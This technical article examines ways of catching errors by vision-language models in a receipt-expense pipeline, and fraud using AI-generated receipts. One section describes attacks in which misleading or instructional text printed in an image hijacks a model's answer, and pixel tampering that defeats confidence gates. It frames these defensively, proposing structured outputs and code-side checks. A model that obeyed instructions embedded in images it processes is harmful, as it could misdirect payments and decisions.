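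| Blanked or altered image | One per version, or none with a probe trained in advance |
| Different model | One call to that model |

An extra one-cent call on every receipt in the 100,000-a-day example costs $1,000 a day. Each caught error saves $24.50 after paying for the review, so catching about 41 errors a day pays for the calls. False alarms can cost more than the calls, since a check that rejects 10% of the 97,000 right answers adds $4,850 a day in reviews.

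### Asking the model to review its own answer

Checking an answer can be easier than finding it, as when you test the solution of an equation by substituting it back in. But to check a receipt total such as "$43.20", a model has to read the same blurred digit again, which is no easier than reading it the first time.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested self-review with six open models on five sets of questions about medical images. After a model answered, they showed it the image, the question and its answer in a fresh session and asked whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of the wrong answers. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, although the prompt did not reveal which model had answered. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for a model's own errors, after adjusting for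 how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were.

When asked the question again with the answer hidden, the models repeated the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases. Five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general images than on medical ones, so the 71% acceptance rate is probably too high for receipts.

More rounds of review did not help either. Over five rounds of feedback and revision, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, and the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of their initial errors, depending on the dataset. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) also reports that models prompted to correct themselves rarely change an answer, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

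Self-review worked better when Jin, Zhao and colleagues turned it into a narrow visual test. The model answers again without seeing its first answer, and a prompt turns the difference between the two into a neutral question. If the readings were $48.20 and $43.20, the question could be "What is the second digit of the total?" A fresh session answers it from the image, and the first answer is kept only if this observation supports it.

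On average across the five datasets, this method reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from about 73% to 40%. But the published averages imply that the share of right answers accepted also fell, from about 84% to 62%. At those rates, clerks would have to review about 38,700 receipts to catch 1,800 of the 3,000 errors. The confidence gate in the receipt example catches as many with 10,000 reviews.

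### Looking again at a crop

A crop gives the model new information because it shows small print at a higher resolution. *From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) tested this on screenshots by giving a model an instruction and asking it where to click. Gemini 3.8 was told to "only allow values from a list" in an Excel menu, and it clicked on "Time". A second call, on a zoomed crop, returned a point on "List".

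On 200 screenshots, zooming in cut Gemini 3.8's misses by 65% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 41%. GPT-6.1 showed no significant change. Voting over three clicks by the same model reduced misses by at most 13%, so for the two models that improved, zooming in helped more than repeating the click.

A crop may help even when the full photo is sharp enough, because removing the rest of the picture could make a model more likely to use visual detail it has already encoded. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated that the detail needed for the right answer was present in the model's internal activations for 84% of a LLaVA model's wrong answers and 70% of a Qwen model's.

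Some errors can be caught without a second model call. Shi and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 to list every shape in 50 crowded pictures and state how many of each type there were. The list was exactly right for 20 pictures, but the stated counts were wrong for 19 of those. Counting the listed shapes in code avoids this error. An expense system can likewise have the model list the items on a receipt, then count them in code.

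### Looking again before sending an image to a person

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, used crops to decide whether a gate could accept a claim. In their main test, they gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, 3,000 photos, each with a claim that a certain object was present. Each claim's score was its log-probability with the photo minus its log-probability with a black image. If the score was borderline, they rescored the claim on five zoomed crops and used the highest score.

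The table shows certified coverage, the coverage at which a statistical bound on the accepted error rate holds.

| Limit on accepted error rate | Without looking again | Looking again at borderline claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6% |
| 10% | 23% | 32% |
| 20% | 28% | 42% |

At a 10% limit, the second look added nine percentage points of coverage for about two extra model passes per claim. At 5%, it appears to reduce coverage, but only because the researchers tried many definitions of "borderline", and each additional definition requires a stricter statistical bound. With an equally strict bound, the method without a second look would have certified only 4% of claims.

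When every claim got a second look, the gate certified 22% of claims at the 10% error limit, no better than without one. The highest of several scores can't be lower than the original, so adding crops raises the scores of false claims too. As a result, when Xu and colleagues added crops but kept the threshold chosen without them, the gate exceeded the error limit in all 300 repetitions of the test. An operator who adds a second look must therefore choose the threshold again, using labelled images that have gone through the same steps.

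Coverage was low partly because the test paired many photos with false claims. But on claims from the model's own captions, about a fifth of which were false, certified coverage at the 10% limit rose only from 24% to 34%.

### Scoring the evidence that a model cites

A pipeline can also ask the model to show where it found its answer. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, have the answering model return crops along with its answer. A small second model then gives three scores: whether the answer is correct, whether the crops show the relevant part of the image (localisation), and whether the answer fits the crops (coherence). The confidence score is

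confidence = 0.6 × correctness + 0.3 × localisation + 0.1 × coherence

Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the small model on answers from one open model, then used it unchanged on OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The table compares its coverage with that of an otherwise identical model trained only to predict correctness.

| Test and error limit | o3: correctness only | o3: SIEVES | Gemini 3 Pro: correctness only | Gemini 3 Pro: SIEVES |
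|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small details in large photos (V* Bench), 5% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 40.7% | 95.0% |
| Very high-resolution photos (HR-Bench-8k), 1% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| Diagrams, tables and aerial images (MME-RealWorld-Lite), 5% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 12.2% |
| Phone photos by blind people (VizWiz), 20% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 8.1% |

SIEVES did better in every row, but Gemini was right on 94.3% of the questions behind the 95.0% figure, so a gate could accept almost everything and stay near the 5% limit. At the 1% limit, which is closer to what a payment system needs, at least 85% of the images would go to people. These limits are also measured on the test questions themselves, so they don't guarantee the error rate on new images.

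The SIEVES scoring call takes about 0.4% as much compute as the answer, while asking the answering model five times and measuring agreement takes about five times as much as asking once. On V* Bench, averaged over the answering models, agreement gave 59% coverage and SIEVES gave 43%. On HR-Bench-8k at the 1% limit, agreement gave no coverage and SIEVES gave 5%.

For receipts, SIEVES should be best at catching a value taken from the wrong place, such as a subtotal returned as the total. It is less suited to catching misread digits. If the crop shows the right line but the model reads $48.20 as $43.20, the localisation score stays high, and the other two scores drop only if the small model reads the digit correctly.

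### Blanking the image

As with Byun and colleagues' altered images, comparing a value's probability with and without the photo shows whether the value depends on the photo. This test suits invented values, such as an invoice number for a receipt that has none. It should compare probabilities rather than text, because the model may invent a different number each time.

The test misses ordinary misreadings. The wrong total of $43.20 depends on the photo, so its probability drops when the image is blanked, just as the right total's would. The test can also flag correct answers, such as a "USD" that the model would have guessed without the photo.

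Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, built this comparison into the training of a probe. They recorded a model's internal activations once with the real image and once with a black one. For questions the model answered correctly, training added a penalty:

penalty = max(0, margin − (confidence with image − confidence with black image))

With a margin of 0.20, confidences of 0.90 and 0.85 give a penalty of 0.15, while 0.90 and 0.60 give none. The probe learns to give low confidence to activations that resemble those from a black image. After training, it needs only the normal pass with the real image.

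Across five open models and seven datasets, including medical images and financial charts, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.786 and a calibration error of 7.1 percentage points. Both were better than the averages of the seven methods it was compared with. But when given one right and one wrong answer, the probe still ranked them in the wrong order more than a fifth of the time, and it doesn't work with closed models.

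### Blurring the relevant part

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the part of the image that a question was about and measured how much the model's probabilities for its next word changed. Across six open models and three benchmarks, the probabilities barely changed on 40% to 97% of the questions. On a group of these questions, a simple classifier trained on each model's image encoder, the part that turns pixels into numbers, told blurred images from clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the model's most likely next word changed on only 2% to 11% of them.

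The experiment doesn't fully establish Zhang's conclusion that models often fail to use visual evidence. Someone can notice that a spoon is blurred and still recognise it, so an unchanged answer may be correct. In a test of one model, blurring the whole image reduced the share of questions with barely any change from about 42% to 6%.

The dangerous cases are answers that are wrong, insensitive to the blur, and confident, in the sense of being above the model's median confidence. On HallusionBench, a test built around misleading charts and illusions, these typically made up 25% to 30% of the least sensitive fifth of answers, or about 5% to 6% of all answers. They were less common on the other two benchmarks.

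Sensitivity to blur was a poor general error detector, with an AUROC typically between 0.45 and 0.60. Ordinary token confidence was the best signal in 10 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Sensitivity to blur had an AUROC of 0.87 with Qwen2.5-VL-32B on multiple-choice science questions, but there were only 46 questions. For Qwen3-VL-8B on one benchmark, the most sensitive answers were wrong more often than the least sensitive ones.

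### Changes that should alter the answer

Rotating, recompressing or restyling an image should leave the answer the same, so a changed answer signals a problem. But a consistent misreading also stays the same. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, describe exactly which errors survive an edit. Let *a* be the right answer, *e* the model's error and φ the change that the edit should cause. The edit can't reveal the error when

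*e*(φ(*a*)) = φ(*e*(*a*))

Suppose a model reads every bar in a chart as twice its height, so it reports 20 for a bar of 10. Redrawing the chart with the bar tripled to 30 also triples the model's answer, to 60, so the error stays hidden. Adding 5 to the original bar instead makes the model report 30 rather than the expected 25 (20 + 5), which exposes the error. Using both tests, one that multiplies the bar's height and one that adds to it, reveals every consistent error that multiplies the right value or adds a fixed amount to it.

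The method needs the data behind a picture to redraw it, so it can't check incoming receipts. Before launch, an operator can use it on synthetic receipts by changing a printed total by a known amount and checking that the extracted total changes by the same amount.

A few edits to ordinary photos can help catch errors. When Xu and colleagues checked claims that one object is to the left of another, comparing the photo with a blank image was barely better than chance (AUROC 0.57). Comparing it with a mirrored copy, in which a true claim becomes false, raised the AUROC to 0.77. Turning photos upside down to check "above" and "below" didn't work at all, probably because models are rarely trained on upside-down scenes.

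### Asking a different model

Suppose two models each read the same 100,000 receipts a day and misread 3% of them. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of receipts, or 90 a day. If the second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors, both are wrong on 0.6 × 3% = 1.8%, or 1,800 a day, which is 20 times as many.

The table assumes that clerks review every disagreement and that the two models give the same wrong value whenever both are wrong.

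| | Independent errors | Second model repeats 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on which both models agree | 90 | 1,800 |
| Receipts on which they disagree | 5,820 | 2,400 |
| Accepted error rate | 0.10% | 1.84% |

The models disagree less often when they share more errors. An operator who sees only the disagreement rate could therefore mistake the worse pair of models for the better one.

The closest measurement with a current model comes from Shi and colleagues' screenshot test. A second call to GPT-6.1 caught 17% of the model's misses. A different, cheaper model caught 61% of them but also flagged more screenshots.

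Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, compared 17 open vision-language models from eight families on questions about photos. The correlation between two models' results was 0.67 on average within a family and 0.53 across families. For two models with the same error rate *p* and a correlation *r*,

share of images both get wrong = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

At an error rate of 3%, a correlation of 0.53 means the second model is also wrong on 54% of the first one's errors, and a correlation of 0.67 means it is wrong on 68%. These figures are rough for receipts, because the 17 models had error rates far above 3%. *FORUM* (2026), a study of models that locate described objects in images, found similar correlations of 0.63 within model families and 0.47 across them.

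Two models can also be wrong in different ways, which a comparison would catch. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests and 42% on another, though most of those models handle only text. If the second model is also wrong on 54% of the first model's errors, as Bugaud's correlation implies, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats about a third of the errors. That is close to the 39% that the cheaper model let through on screenshots. The 60% in the receipt example is therefore pessimistic for two unrelated models and optimistic for a second call to the same one.

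Two models with different names can still make the same errors. In the same 2025 study, a Llama vision model and a text-only Llama model gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, because the developer built one on a relative of the other. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so replacing both models with better ones may reduce errors without making the two any more independent of each other.

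### Flagging, judging and voting

A second model's answer can serve as a flag for possible errors or as a vote. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a flag when transcribing text from images. Several models transcribe the same image, and the method accepts transcriptions that are similar enough to each other and sends the rest to a stronger model.

Voting is riskier because a majority can overrule the one model that is right. On one benchmark in Bugaud's study, the best single model was 86.3% accurate and a weighted vote of all 17 models was 86.7% accurate. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right and the majority was wrong. Statistically, the 17 models were equivalent to about three independent voters.

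The second model can also judge the first one's answer. *When to Rethink* (2026) found that an outside judge improved the final answers of small Qwen models, and that the size of the gain depended on the judge's ability. For receipts, it seems safer to have the second model read the photo independently, since a judge sees a plausible value before it looks at the photo.

The second reader does not have to be a large model. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that measures how well a text matches an image to decide when to reject an answer. For receipts, a text-recognition program is a more natural choice. Kumar found that a classifier using only such a program's signals ranked invoice errors better than one using token probabilities. A program that reads characters without interpreting the receipt should also be less likely to replace an unusual price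 with a more typical one, although both readers can misread a smudged digit.

### Answers driven by expectation

Models share errors partly because they have learned the same facts about what things usually look like. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar subjects, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a puma. They asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the stripes or legs.

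All five models answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17%, and no model exceeded 21%. About 76% of the answers would have been correct for the normal subject, such as three stripes. Repeating the experiment five times changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point, so asking again would not have exposed the errors. Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the image helped slightly. But a simple classifier could predict the number of legs from the models' image encoders with 95% accuracy.

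Newer models still make this kind of error. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count. The 49.5% doesn't measure progress since 2025, because the pictures are different and mostly involve small numbers.

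Warning models that some images were altered raised their accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points. Reasoning raised it by 3.8 points in the four models tested with it. Models gave the usual count more often when something was missing (64% to 67% of answers) than when something had been added (22% to 36%).

Models have similar expectations about receipts. Wang and colleagues found that models added a tax line that was not on the receipt and read "$" as US dollars on Canadian receipts. A second model with the same expectations could well agree with both errors.

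### When agreement gives false reassurance

An answer is more likely to be right when more models agree on it, though even unanimous answers can be wrong. In *FORUM*, answers were right 31% of the time when only one of three models gave them, 60% when two did, and 85% when all three did. When one model repeated an answer consistently but the others contradicted it, that answer was right only 33% of the time. Comparing models therefore exposed errors that repeated calls to one model would have missed.

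Two models can make the same error with high confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on difficult science questions in text. When both chose the same wrong option, each tended to choose it consistently across repeated runs, with average agreement of about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. There were only 12 such questions, but the result suggests that a gate requiring both confidence and agreement can still pass shared errors.

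A test set of ordinary images can hide errors that models share. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested how four commercial models read the direction of symbols on eye charts. The models shared a tendency to answer "right", so on a chart where every symbol pointed right, they would agree and be correct even if they hadn't read the symbols. Similarly, two models that always answer "USD" look reliable on a sample of mostly American receipts. The operator should also compare them on foreign receipts, receipts without tax and receipts with unusual prices.

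A second model can still pay for itself in the receipt pipeline. At 90% coverage, the confidence gate accepts 90,000 receipts, including 1,200 with errors. Reading each one again costs one cent, or $900 in total. If the second model wrongly disagrees with 1% of the 88,800 correct answers, reviewing those costs another $444. The check breaks even if it catches 55 errors, or 4.6% of the 1,200. A second call to GPT-6.1 caught 17% of errors on screenshots. At that rate, the check would catch 204 receipt errors and save about $3,650 a day, but nearly 1,000 silent errors would remain.

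The operator can measure how often the second model repeats the first model's errors by running it on receipts the first is known to have misread. With 100 such receipts, a measured share of 60% is accurate to within about ten percentage points. The test should use errors that passed the confidence gate, because the second model may repeat those more often than errors the gate catches.

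## What happens when someone alters an image to mislead the pipeline?

Ordinary edge cases reach the pipeline by chance. A photo of an unusual ferry ticket, or one taken in a dark restaurant, is more likely to cause an error, but nobody picked it for that reason. Someone who alters images to mislead the pipeline submits only those that seem likely to lead to a payment without raising a flag. The accepted error rate of 1.33% in the receipt example doesn't apply to this person's receipts, because it is an average over the photos that employees happen to send.

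The sender can also try again. Suppose a gate stops 90% of altered photos and a rejection has no consequences. If the attempts are independent, someone who sends five has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one through, and someone who sends ten has a 65% chance. A sender who learns from each rejection does better. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, describes a clothing seller who pointed out oddities in a buyer's photo of a cut-up garment. The buyer dropped the refund request, filed it again the next day, and got the money from the shopping platform over the seller's objection.

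Text in an image can give the model a false clue or an instruction, and pixel changes too small for a person to notice can change its output. An edited or generated photo can also serve as evidence of something that never happened.

### Misleading text in the picture

A vision-language model reads any writing in an image and tends to treat it as evidence. If someone adds a false label to a photo of an object, the model may answer with the word on the label. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested this with 8,558 questions, each paired with an altered image. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered 73% correctly, and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got 33% to 47%. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy ranged from 99% on the easiest set of images to 55% on the hardest, where InternVL3.5-8B, one of the open models, got 4.5%.

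The meaning of the added words affects accuracy far more than their appearance does. Two of the open models averaged 57% accuracy on a sample of 600 altered images and 89% on the originals. Blurring, fading, rotating, shrinking or restyling the added text raised accuracy only to 65%. Removing or changing its meaning, such as by substituting a neutral word or random characters, raised it to 87%. A filter for blur and contrast therefore doesn't protect against misleading text, which can be sharp.

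Text in an image can also be an instruction to the model. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, put printed instructions in scenes that ten models viewed through a camera. The instructions had the intended effect in 70% to 98% of tests in simulated surroundings and in more than 80% on a real vehicle, even though the attacker didn't know what the user had asked the model. The tasks were answering questions, planning and navigation, so these rates don't carry over to receipts. They are more worrying for a pipeline that processes camera footage, because anyone who can put up a sign in view of the camera can show the model instructions.

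### How well QuISE works

QuISE defends against misleading text in an image without access to the model's internals. It finds the text that could affect the answer, then makes two copies of the image, replacing that text with different unrelated words in each. The model answers the question for both copies. If the two answers match, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the model's answer to the original image.

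Across the four models, QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the answers that misleading text had turned from right to wrong. It introduced errors into 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that were right despite the text. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 86% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 47% to 78% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

A defence that prompted the model to inspect the image for suspicious text or logos before answering did much worse. It recovered only 18.8% to 29.2% of the misled answers and spoiled 2.3% to 13.0% of the good ones. With GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy was slightly lower than with no defence.

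The harm rate of about 1% was measured only on altered images, and most images in a pipeline are unaltered. On unaltered images, QuISE's effect depends on whether the answer is written in the picture. In 9,006 predictions about aircraft, food and everyday objects, QuISE did not make any right answers wrong. But on questions that require reading, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept only about 80% of its normal score when QuISE was used.

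This makes QuISE a poor fit for receipts, because the printed total is the kind of writing it replaces. If the model uses the subtotal instead in both copies, the two answers match and a wrong amount replaces the right one. Losses close to a fifth on unaltered receipts would far exceed what the company could save on altered ones. QuISE is better suited to sorting photos of damaged goods, where the model rarely has to read anything.

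### Text as data, never as instructions

For receipts, the design of the pipeline offers better protection. The words on a photo come from the sender, so the pipeline should copy them as data and never follow them as instructions. The prompt can state this rule, but the weak results for prompting suggest that a prompt can't enforce it.

Code can provide much of the protection against altered images. If the model may return only a merchant, a date and an amount in fixed formats, an instruction printed on the receipt can at worst put a wrong value in one of those fields. It can't approve the payment, because ordinary code compares the amount with the company's limits.

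Free-text fields need more care. In OpenAI's expense tutorial, the sender's handwritten notes reach the second model call, which decides whether the expense needs an audit. The operator can have code apply the audit rules instead of the model, or pass the second call only numbers, dates and yes/no values, such as whether the receipt has a handwritten "X". Clerks can still read the full notes.

The model should also be allowed only to return values. If it can send email, change bank details or release a payment, an instruction that fools it can do much more damage. An expense system should pay only into the account that payroll already has on file for the employee, so that nothing written on a receipt can redirect the money. A building with a fire camera should also keep its smoke detectors, because a printed sign has no effect on them.

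### Pixel changes that nobody can see

A person looking at a photo won't notice small pixel changes. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that altering images can reverse a confidence gate's ranking of right and wrong answers without changing the answers, so confidence is no defence against this kind of tampering.

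A clerk who opened such a photo would probably read it correctly, but clerks open only the photos that the gate sends them. For an expense system, these photos are still a smaller worry than fake receipts. The reported fraud cases involve generated or edited pictures, which take far less skill to make.

### Fake photos as evidence

A fake receipt can get through even when the model reads it correctly. The photo shows a total of $48.20 and the model reads $48.20, but the payment is wrong because nobody bought the meal. Checks that compare the answer with the image all pass. The amounts add up, the confidence is justifiably high, and a second model reads the same total.

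The firmest evidence of such fraud is a criminal case in Hengshan county, in the Chinese province of Hunan, where a court convicted a man of claiming refunds with AI-generated pictures of rotten durian and other expensive fruit. According to 肖, he collected refunds on more than 100 orders worth over 16,000 yuan and resold the fruit, which was in perfect condition.

Two entries in the OECD's AI incident monitor describe the same pattern elsewhere. *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026) lists fake damage photos on Vinted, Amazon and Fnac. *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026) describes a surge in China of refund claims that use fake images. AI writes the monitor's summaries, and the OECD does not present them as its official view, so they show that the problem has been reported in several places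 but not how large it is.

In the United States, the head of the bedding company Boll & Branch noticed that the sheets in a customer's photo were torn in a way that cotton doesn't fray. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026) reports that one of the pictures still had an AI watermark, and that a search of recent tickets turned up a handful more. These fakes were crude, and a company that catches only this kind can't tell how many claims it has paid on the basis of more convincing ones.

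Insurers publish large fraud totals, but these cover every kind of fraud. The Association of British Insurers put the bogus claims detected in 2025 at £1.34 billion (Hughes, 2026, *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals pursue higher-value claims*). The insurer Aviva (2026) identified more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in the same year, an average of about £12,700. Aviva says a growing number of claims include AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly invented accident scenes and vehicle damage, but it gives no figure for them. Most of the motor fraud it describes involves older methods, such as inflating repair and car-hire costs.

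### How common are fake receipts?

The figures for expense fraud come mostly from companies that sell protection against it. AppZen, which makes expense-auditing software, found no AI-generated receipts among the fraudulent documents it flagged in March 2025. By September the share was about 14%, as Fox Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts* and the accountancy body ICAEW (2025) both reported. By mid-May 2026 it was 70.8%, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026).

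These are shares of the fakes that AppZen caught, not of all receipts. The rise shows that cheats have changed their tools, though some of it could reflect AppZen's software getting better at recognizing AI images. The 70.8% represents only 1,471 AI-generated receipts, from 745 employees at 174 companies, claiming $148,143 in total. AppZen's co-founder Kunal Verma acknowledges in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes remain "an extremely small percentage of all receipts".

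In a survey for Emburse, which sells expense management software, 40% of US employees admitted having used AI to make a fake receipt, including 19% who invented a purchase and 15% who inflated one. This is hard to reconcile with AppZen's count, since at least one of AppZen's examples comes from one of the ten largest US companies. Either AppZen misses nearly all fakes, or the survey greatly overstates the problem. Both companies benefit if employers are worried about fake receipts.

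The amounts matter more for designing a gate. The AI-generated receipts averaged about $100, compared with $182 for older fakes made from templates, and one employee submitted 45 with an average just under $50. Verma argues that people choose small sums to stay below the limit for automatic approval. The numbers fit this explanation but don't prove it, because meals and taxi rides are cheap anyway. Either way, a rule that sends only large receipts to clerks will miss most of these fakes.

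Retailers' automatic refunds have the same weakness. Forter, which sells fraud prevention, says it stopped an $800,000 fraud ring that bought cheap items, submitted pictures that showed them broken, and received instant refunds while keeping the goods (Home of Direct Commerce, *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising*).

### Detectors of generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images look for traces the generator leaves in the picture. Most developers train and test them on photos of everyday scenes. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on both everyday photos and documents. They took 545 everyday photos and 545 camera photos of books, receipts, tickets and other documents, and had the same generators redraw both sets. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the real images. The table shows the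 four best detectors.

| Detector | AI versions of everyday photos caught | AI versions of documents caught |
|---|---|---|
| DDA | 72.7% | 59.4% |
| B-Free | 65.3% | 51.5% |
| MIRROR | 56.2% | 49.4% |
| OmniAID | 38.0% | 29.5% |

The other two caught less than 20% of either kind. Documents are harder partly because they are mostly blank paper, and the traces are concentrated in small areas, especially around dense text. Many detectors examine only the centre of the image and can miss these traces. Training on documents narrowed the gap but did not close it.

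Performance also depends heavily on which generator made the picture. On documents, DDA caught 95% of the images processed with part of Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older generator that is common in detectors' training data, but 23% for one setting of FLUX.1, a newer generator. All the generators in this comparison were open models, whereas news reports link the rise in fake receipts to image models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. So an operator can't assume the 59.4% figure applies to the fakes employees send today.

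*AEGIS* (2026), a benchmark from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, reports similar results for scientific images. It used 25 generators, and average accuracy on its forensic tests was below 50% for 11 of them. The best specialist detector told real images from generated ones with 79.5% accuracy. The problem also affects identity documents. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of forged identity documents, uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between benchmark results and performance in service. It attributes the gap to test sets that cover too few kinds of attack and too few AI-generated documents.

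### Why most flags are false

Even a detector much better than these would mostly flag unaltered receipts, because altered ones are rare. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 daily photos are altered, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It flags 90 altered photos and 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 unaltered ones, so roughly 4% of its 2,088 flags are correct.

| Altered photos per day | Detector | Altered photos flagged | Honest photos flagged | Share of flags that are real |
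|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| 10 | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 9 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| 100 | Catches 59.4%, wrongly flags 5% | 59 | 4,995 | 1.2% |

The last row uses DDA's results on documents. Its flags would occupy more than ten clerks at one minute per photo.

A flag that is right 4% of the time can still be worth checking. If each fake costs the company $100, in line with AppZen's average, the expected loss on a flagged receipt is $4.30, more than the $0.50 cost of a review. The first detector in the table saves more than its reviews cost as long as there are more than about 11 altered receipts a day. This assumes that the clerk can recognise a fake, which isn't certain. SAP Concur, another seller of expense software, tells its customers "Do not trust your eyes", according to its head of product marketing.

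If the company instead refused payment because of a flag, it would turn down about 22 honest employees for every fake it stopped. Insurers face this problem with real claims. O’Hanlon (2026), in *Woodgate & Clark’s Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, reports that an investigator at a British claims firm worries that people are dismissing genuine footage. The law firm Debevoise, in *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), likewise warns insurers against slowing down or wrongly denying claims in their effort to stop fakes.

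### Evidence from outside the photo

A clerk can settle many of these cases by checking whether the purchase took place. If the employee paid with a company card, software can compare the receipt's merchant, time and amount with the card record. Suppose this clears 80% of the honest receipts that the detector flagged and none of the fakes. Clerks then have about 490 receipts to investigate instead of nearly 2,090. About 400 of these are honest and 90 are fake, so the share of fakes rises from 4% to 18%.

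DDA caught more than half of the generated documents, so PYMNTS goes too far when it says this matching is the only defence left because an AI-generated receipt contains nothing to detect. Matching also has gaps. It doesn't work for cash, and a card record shows that a payment took place but not that the purchase was for work.

Insurers can ask for more evidence because their claims are larger. A live inspection makes sense for a £12,700 claim but not for a $48 dinner. Debevoise suggests several photos from different angles and distances with an object for scale, the original file, a live video call in which the adjuster directs the camera, or a visit.

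### Provenance records

Some image files carry a digitally signed record of how they were made, using an industry standard called C2PA. Fox Business reports that images from OpenAI's tools carry C2PA data. If a receipt's record shows that an image generator made it, the pipeline can send it to a clerk with hardly any risk of a false flag. This check costs almost nothing to run, and it doesn't require a detector trained on that generator's images.

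A missing record means very little, because many honest photos have none and ordinary handling can remove one. A lawyer in the article by 肖 notes that shopping platforms often compress pictures on upload, which can destroy the original data. An expense system should therefore read the record before it resizes or compresses the photo, and keep the original file in case of a later dispute.

A company could go further and accept only photos taken inside its own app, which could sign each picture as the camera takes it. That would exclude files from image generators, but a photo of a fake paper receipt would still carry a valid signature.

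### Limits for each sender

All these checks treat each photo separately, but people who cheat often do it more than once. At the very large company in AppZen's data, 41% of those caught were repeat offenders, and the largest total for one person was equivalent to $12,900. A $50 limit on each receipt would do little against the employee with 45 receipts averaging just under that amount. If the company instead paid each employee at most $200 a month without a matching card record, the fifth receipt in a month would go to a clerk, assuming all were close to the average.

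Such a limit also removes most of the advantage of repeated attempts. The gate should count rejected and withdrawn claims towards the limit, and a rejection should lead to closer checks on the sender's next receipts. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, proposes a similar scheme for shopping platforms in the article by 肖. Software would make the first decision on small, ordinary refunds. A person would check claims from frequent claimants, new accounts and large orders, comparing the photo with the seller's own pictures, the packing video and the delivery record. The rule for new accounts matters because a banned customer can open another one. Employers have an easier task because an employee can't re-register under a new name.

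## What error rate can be guaranteed for images nobody reviews?

Checking a random sample of accepted receipts can put an upper limit on the share with errors, though an exact count would require checking them all. The limit has a confidence level, usually 95%, and holds only while new receipts come from the same mix as the sample.

### A sample with no errors

Suppose clerks check *n* receipts picked at random from those the gate accepted, and every one is right. If the true accepted error rate is *p*, each receipt has a 1 − *p* chance of being right, so the chance of a sample with no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support "at most 1%" at 95% confidence, the sample must be so large that a gate with a 1% error rate would produce a clean one no more than 5% of the time:

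0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The clerks therefore need 299 receipts without an error. To claim "at most 0.1%", they need 2,995, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2. A common shortcut for the upper limit is 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Medical researchers use it to put an upper limit on the rate of side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* describes a formula for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, claiming "at most 1%" requires 459 receipts without an error.

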